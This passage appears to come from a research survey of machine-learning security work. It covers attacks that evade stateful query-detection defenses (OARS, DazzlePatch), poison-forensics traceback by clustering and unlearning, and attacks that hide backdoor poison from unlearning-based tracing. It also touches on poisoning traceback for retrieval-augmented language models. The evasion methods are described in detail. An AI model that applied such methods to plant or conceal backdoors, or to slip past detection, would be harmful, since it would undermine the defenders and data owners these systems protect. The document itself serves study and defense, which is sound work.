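The low figures from Lee and colleagues rest on 20 images per dataset and a limit of 50,000 queries, half the limit the other two groups set. Those two groups agree that Blacklight fails on CIFAR-10 and that at least one attack nearly always works on ImageNet. The contrast with the lab's own results is partly due to an easier goal, since Square, SurFree and Boundary could succeed with any wrong label in Feng and colleagues' tests. But NES had to produce a particular wrong label, as in the lab's tests, and it did best of all.

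SurFree needed little help from OARS to evade Blacklight. Even when the attacker skipped the noise-tuning stage and only tried another variation after each refusal, the attack succeeded on 79% of CIFAR-10 images and 71% of ImageNet images. Blacklight's evaluation had included SurFree with attackers who kept submitting after refusals, but evidently without this small change.

Evading Blacklight also added little to the cost of an attack. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, NES with OARS took about 1,500 queries, compared with 900 on an undefended model. At commercial prices, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest increase was about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet.

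Feng and colleagues then tried to repair Blacklight. They lowered the similarity needed to flag a query, which raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Changing the window and the rounding step, replacing the hash, or adding a second stateful defense didn't help either. Returning random labels instead of refusals would give the attacker less information, but an attacker could then get a wrong answer by submitting the same unaltered image twice. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues derive upper limits on the detection rate for a general class of similarity measures, so some of this trade-off with false positives is built into the approach.

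A rough adaptation of OARS that inserted and removed words and spaces also succeeded against the text version of Blacklight 78% of the time, though it altered 20% of the words on average.

Later attacks have evaded Blacklight in other ways. Lee and colleagues evaded it with a Boundary attack that randomly shifts one value in each window, even with the salt enabled. Their method resembles the tailored attack that had failed in the lab's tests, but Lee and colleagues show only an example and give no success rate. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight detected none of the paper's randomised attacks on ImageNet.

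### Defenses built to resist OARS

Three later defenses look for signs of an attack that are harder to disguise than matching pixels. AdvQDet compares images using CLIP, a large model that turns pictures into lists of numbers according to their content. Wang and colleagues trained CLIP further to give similar lists to altered versions of the same picture. When AdvQDet finds a match, it returns the earlier query's answer instead of refusing, so the attacker learns nothing new. QPA, from *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), links each query to its most similar predecessor and looks for suspicious patterns in the resulting graph. GWAD examines the changes between consecutive queries. The developers of all three claim to reduce the success rate of OARS to zero.

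In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested these claims with other attacks. GWAD's designers hadn't tested it with a limit on the largest change to any one value. With that limit set at 0.05, the ordinary Square attack succeeded against it more than 99% of the time. Against QPA, the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time, and 59.5% when it changed more squares at once.

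AdvQDet was much stronger, and OARS failed completely against it. AdvQDet flagged nearly everything after the third query, so the attacker could not learn by comparing accepted and refused queries. Ali and colleagues therefore designed a new attack, DazzlePatch. It works on the middle of the picture and surrounds it with the border of a different photograph in every query, so that the queries no longer look alike. At the end it puts the original border back. At AdvQDet's budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded 21% of the time on the first run and 39% after nine restarts. With more restarts and a budget of 0.09, it reached 75.5%. Randomly cropping each incoming image cut that to 49%.

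AdvQDet also mistakes harmless images for repeated queries. At the stricter of its two matching thresholds, it treated 32% of "speed limit 30" signs and 73% of "speed limit 80" signs as repeats of a different sign. Because it answers a supposed repeat with the earlier label, an ordinary user could get the wrong speed limit.

Lee and colleagues try to reduce false alarms by adding a second check. After collecting similar queries, they test whether the model's confidence in the original label follows a trend over time. It should follow one during an attack, because each query builds on the last, but vary more or less at random across a series of camera stills. The combined system caught all 100 attack sequences on each of two datasets and flagged none of the harmless sequences, including the camera stills that Blacklight had mistaken for attacks.

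They also report that OARS never succeeded against the first stage of their system. This is weak evidence on CIFAR-10, because their version of OARS never beat Blacklight there either, while the other two groups' versions nearly always beat it. The ImageNet result is more informative, since the same attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of the images, but it comes from only 20 images.

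## How poison forensics traces a misclassification to its training data

Trapdoors and Blacklight both did well in the lab's own tests and then failed against outsiders who adapted to them. Shan and colleagues started their forensics paper from this pattern. If attackers routinely break new defenses, a defender also needs a way to find the cause of a successful attack. Network investigators already do this when they trace a flood of malicious traffic back to its source. A single successful investigation can expose an attacker who has evaded all the earlier ones, so Shan and colleagues expect the risk of exposure to deter some attacks. Forensics can also trace poison that no inspection of the data would catch, such as poison added by someone who breaks into the server after the inspection but before training.

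### What the investigator has

The investigation starts from one misclassified input, xₐ, and the wrong label the model gave it, yₐ. The investigator also has the model and everything used to train it, but doesn't know what kind of attack took place. The attacker may know how the traceback works, but can't see the finished weights or interfere with the training beyond supplying poison. If the company kept records of where each sample came from, the result can point to a dishonest supplier or a breached server.

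Measuring how much each training sample contributed to the error works badly. Shan and colleagues tried this with influence functions, a standard way to estimate one sample's effect on a model's output. On CIFAR-10, precision and recall were both below 69%, and on ImageNet the computation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics cards. They therefore search for groups of samples.

### Clustering and unlearning

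The method first works out how each training sample x affects the model F. It computes the gradient

∇θ ℓ(F(x), NULL)

where θ stands for the weights of the model's last layer and ℓ is the loss. NULL is an answer that gives every class the same probability, as if the model had learned nothing about x. The gradient therefore describes how the last layer would have to change for the model to forget x. Samples that taught the model similar things have similar gradients, and a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, divides them into two groups.

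The next step is to make the model forget one of the groups, D₁. Retraining without it would be slow, so the method fine-tunes the existing model to minimise

Σ ℓ(F(x), NULL) over D₁ + Σ ℓ(F(x), y) over D \ D₁

where D is the whole training set. The first sum pushes the model towards knowing nothing about D₁, and the second preserves its answers on everything else. The result is a new model, F⁻. The group D₁ counts as innocent if

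ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

Removing clean data leaves the model at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, because the poison then makes up a larger share of the remaining data. The method discards the clean group, splits the other one in two and repeats the test until it can't discard anything more. Whatever is left is the suspected poison.

In a made-up example, a training set has 1,000 road signs, including 50 poison images that carry a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit". Given a stop sign with a sticker, the model assigns a 90% probability to "speed limit". The loss for that label is the negative natural logarithm of 0.9, about 0.11.

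In the first round, clustering produces group A, with 600 clean images, and group B, with 350 clean images and all 50 poison images. After the model unlearns A, its confidence in "speed limit" rises to 95% and the loss falls to 0.05, so the method rules out A. Unlearning B cuts the confidence to 1% and raises the loss to 4.6, so the method keeps B for the next round.

In the second round, the method splits B into group C, with 348 clean images and one poison image, and group D, with two clean images and 49 poison images. Unlearning C raises the confidence to 93%, a loss of 0.07, so the method discards C. It can't divide the 51 images in D further without weakening the misclassification, so it reports all of them. Precision is 49/51, or 96%, and recall is 49/50, or 98%.

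As the example shows, a group can pass the test with some poison in it. Shan and colleagues prove that if the loss on poison inputs doesn't rise when D₁ is absent, the remaining data has at least as high a share of poison as the full set, but D₁ may still contain some. The version of the proof that covers ordinary training also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The method therefore depends on the clustering to separate clean data from poison, and the evidence that it does so is experimental.

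### Results on six attacks

Three of the attacks were dirty-label. BadNets is the yellow-sticker attack, Trojan uses a trigger optimised for the model, and the physical backdoor uses real eyeglasses in photos of faces. The other three were clean-label. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew use no trigger, while the malware backdoor uses a combination of 128 software features to make malicious programs pass as harmless. Shan and colleagues traced 1,000 misclassifications for each combination of attack and dataset.

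| Attack | Training data | Share poisoned | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | 2.6 million faces | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor | 762 faces | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
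| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | 600,000 programs | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The running times are for one graphics card. Splitting the slowest job across five machines cut its time to about 50 minutes. On CIFAR-10, tracing BadNets took about three rounds of clustering, while Bullseye Polytope took about eleven because its clean-label poison is much closer to the clean data.

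The innocence test separated poison groups from innocent ones by a wide margin. For the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the misclassified input was 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned an innocent group and rose to 6.91 after it unlearned a poison group.

Existing defenses did much worse when Shan and colleagues adapted them for forensics. Spectral Signatures, which looks for statistical outliers in a model's activations, and the lab's own Neural Cleanse both had over 91% precision on BadNets and Trojan. But Spectral Signatures had only 43% precision on the physical backdoor and 2% on the malware backdoor, and Neural Cleanse found nothing on either. Two defenses against triggerless clean-label attacks had between 35% and 58% precision on those attacks.

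The poison that the method missed seems to have contributed little to the attack. When Shan and colleagues removed the missed samples from the physical backdoor and repeated the attack, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed a random set of poison samples of the same size. But a company cleaning its data would remove the poison it found and retrain on the rest, including the missed samples. *Potion* (2024), a paper on unlearning poison, describes how undiscovered samples can make the trigger work again even after full retraining. For BadNets on ImageNet, a recall of 99.1% leaves more than 1,100 poison images in the training set.

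### What it cost attackers to hide

Shan and colleagues then gave the attacker the training data, the model's architecture and training settings, and the details of the traceback. The attacker could change each input value by up to 10%. The researchers tried four main ways of confusing the clustering.

The attacker's first countermeasure was to make the poison's gradients resemble those of clean samples. This cut the Trojan attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28%, and the traceback still had 96% precision and 97% recall. When the attacker made the poison resemble clean samples even more closely, the attack stopped working.

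The second countermeasure was to add harmless "helper" samples that fill the gap between the clean and poison clusters. With 10,000 helpers, Trojan succeeded only 21% of the time, and precision fell by 5.7 points to 94.1%. Shan and colleagues report this drop but also write that no countermeasure lowered precision or recall by as much as 4%. Ten helpers reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 13%, and twenty reduced it to zero.

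The third was to split the poison into two separate clusters. Trojan attacks still worked at least 97% of the time, but the split did little to hide the poison. Samples with the same trigger and target label still ended up close together, and the tracing's precision and recall stayed around 97%. The triggerless attacks need their poison in exact positions, so splitting it made them fail quickly.

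The fourth countermeasure was to plant two different triggers for the same label and put both on one input. The two sets of poison had the same effect on the model, so they fell into the same cluster, and precision and recall stayed above 98.4%. When the attacker poisoned half of the training set, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%, even if the attacker also used the other countermeasures.

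### Where the method can fail

Someone has to notice the misclassification and suspect poisoning rather than an ordinary error or an adversarial example. Shan and colleagues suggest using the first round of the algorithm to tell these apart. Ordinary errors and adversarial examples depend on fine details of the model, so unlearning either half of the data should disturb them. If neither half passes the innocence test, the investigation ends. This test correctly ruled out poisoning for all 2,000 adversarial examples and 500 ordinary errors they tried.

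Zhao and his colleagues didn't test a false flag, in which an attacker causes a misclassification designed to frame an innocent data supplier. They acknowledge that this could work, though the attacker would need access to the training data. They therefore want reliable records of where the data came from, and a person to confirm any accusation.

The company must also keep its whole training set, which may be impossible if a contract or privacy law requires it to delete the data. And the poison has to form a cluster that the method can separate from the rest of the data. Evan Rose, a researcher at Northeastern University, cautioned in class slides on the paper that one misclassified input may not represent all the poison in a more sophisticated attack, and that a model may learn to give the NULL answer without really forgetting anything.

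### Attacks on the unlearning step

Rose followed up the second doubt in *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies private collaborative learning, in which several data owners train a model together and use cryptography to hide their data from one another. The aim is to identify the dishonest owner rather than individual samples. An earlier system, Camel, unlearns each owner's data in turn and checks whether the misclassification goes away.

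Rose and colleagues worked out what this kind of unlearning does in an idealised model. Suppose a backdoor gives the wrong label with probability p, there are C classes, and the model unlearns a fraction r of the poison. The new probability is

p′ = p + r · (1/C − p)

With ten classes, p = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the probability falls to 0.5, which is easy to notice. If p is 0.12, the probability falls only to 0.11. An attacker can therefore hide by adding random labels to the poison, so that the model's predictions on inputs with the trigger already have low confidence.

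Their second attack is a backdoor that changes every class into a different one, for example cats into dogs and dogs into ships. The model has to recognise a cat before it can label it a dog, so unlearning clean data also weakens the attack and makes honest owners look guilty. The table shows the share of malicious owners that each method found among ten owners on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

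| Attack | Unlearning, one malicious owner | UTrace, one malicious owner | Unlearning, four malicious owners | UTrace, four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BadNets | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% |
| With random labels | 22% | 99.5% | 0% | 95.3% |
| With changed classes | 79% | 100% | 19% | 78.3% |
| With both | 0.6% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 90.0% |

These attacks defeated a method that unlearns each owner's data in turn. The Chicago lab's method clusters the data instead, but it uses the same unlearning objective, so it may have the same weaknesses. If p is 0.12, unlearning all of the poison raises the loss only from 2.12 to 2.30, whereas in the lab's tests it rose from 0.09 to 6.91. The changed-classes attack could be worse, because if unlearning either group weakened the misclassification, the first round would find no innocent group and the investigator would conclude that there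 had been no poisoning.

Methods that test one owner at a time would still have this problem if they retrained from scratch. Rose and colleagues prove that if a model can fit the clean data and the poison equally well, the best model is the same whatever the mixture, so when two owners supply the same poison, leaving out one of them changes nothing. The lab's clustering should handle this better, since it groups samples by effect rather than by owner.

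UTrace avoids unlearning. During training it saves a compressed gradient for every sample at a series of checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model. After a misclassification, it scores each sample z by how closely its gradients match those of the misclassified input:

score(z) = Σ ηₜ · cos(gradient for z, gradient for xₐ)

The sum runs over the checkpoints, and ηₜ is the size of the training step at each one. An owner's score is the average score of their highest-scoring samples, the top 32 for CIFAR-10. Extra copies of a poison sample don't lower its score, so spreading the poison among owners helps the attacker less. The owners can also delete their data after training. The sample score comes from *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022).

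UTrace did worse than unlearning against Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor. In tests with one malicious owner each, it found 35% of those owners, while unlearning found 79%. Against Witches' Brew, UTrace found 50%, and with four malicious owners neither method found any. The lab's 96.8% recall on Witches' Brew counts samples rather than owners, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures. On the malware backdoor, however, UTrace found 98.4% of malicious owners and unlearning found 5.9%.

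### A direct re-test in federated learning

In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends a central server only the changes to the model. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, compared the Chicago method with their own system, FLForensics, in this setting. They gave the Chicago method access to every participant's data, and counted a participant as malicious if the method flagged an above-average share of that participant's samples.

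The Chicago method classified between 60% and 100% of participants correctly across fifteen combinations of attack and dataset. FLForensics classified between 95% and 100% correctly and did better in eleven of the fifteen. The Chicago method's main problem was flagging honest participants as malicious. On CIFAR-10 it found every malicious participant but also flagged 12.5% to 22.5% of the honest ones. Its worst result was on photos of fruit, where it missed half of the malicious participants and flagged 37.5% of the honest ones.

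An honest participant can look like an attacker because of the data they hold. If the attack makes the model mislabel images as "cat", someone with many real cat photos also pushes the model towards that label. FLForensics therefore gives each participant two scores. One measures how far their updates pushed the model towards the wrong label on the misclassified input, and the other measures the same push on an image of random noise. An honest participant with many cat photos scores high on both, while an attacker scores high only on the first.

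Jia and colleagues tried to evade FLForensics by attacking less often or moving the trigger around, but the attacks that got past it rarely worked. For example, when malicious participants attacked in a random fifth of the training rounds, FLForensics missed 35% of these participants, but the backdoor succeeded only 20% of the time. In another test, it missed 10% of the attackers, but retraining without the ones it found cut the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, so FLForensics can be useful even when it misses some attackers.

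This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Chicago method, which wasn't designed for federated learning and had to rely on a crude rule for turning flagged samples into accusations. But Jia and colleagues, who presented the work at NeurIPS in 2025, also report that the method does worse in ordinary training when the data are unbalanced, as they often are in practice.

Nobody seems to have published an attack that breaks the complete Chicago method. That is only weak evidence that the method is robust, and the attacks on unlearning are an obvious starting point for outsiders who want to break it.

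### Other successors

In *PIFC-CLD*, Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler way to trace Bullseye Polytope attacks. They take the training images that carry the label the model wrongly assigned, cluster them by their activations and pick one cluster as the poison. They report 99% precision and 95% recall on CIFAR-10, but with 10% or 20% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.01% in the lab's test. In the paper's text, the poison is the cluster nearer to the misclassified image, but the printed algorithm selects the farther one.

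Other researchers have applied traceback to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. An attacker can plant a false document among them without touching the training data. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) and *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) both address how to find the documents responsible. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces a wrong answer first to a retrieved passage and then to the characters in it that best explain the error. The search is much narrower than the lab's search through training data, because the system can log which passages it retrieved for each question.

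### Recovering after a model leaks

The lab also worked on recovery from model theft. In *Post-breach Recovery*, presented at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in November 2022, Shan, Ding and colleagues described a system called Neo. When a model leaks, its owner replaces it with a new version trained on the same data plus some artificial images, which slightly shift the boundaries between classes. Adversarial examples computed on the leaked model tend to fit that model too closely, so a filter can recognise them by comparing their loss on the old and new versions. The lab assumes that the attacker has every leaked version and its filter, about a tenth of the training data, and limited query access to the new version. It reports that an owner can recover from 7 to 10 successive leaks this way, and that seven adaptive attacks typically lowered this number by less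 than one. The lab designed all seven attacks itself, and no one else seems to have published an attack on Neo.
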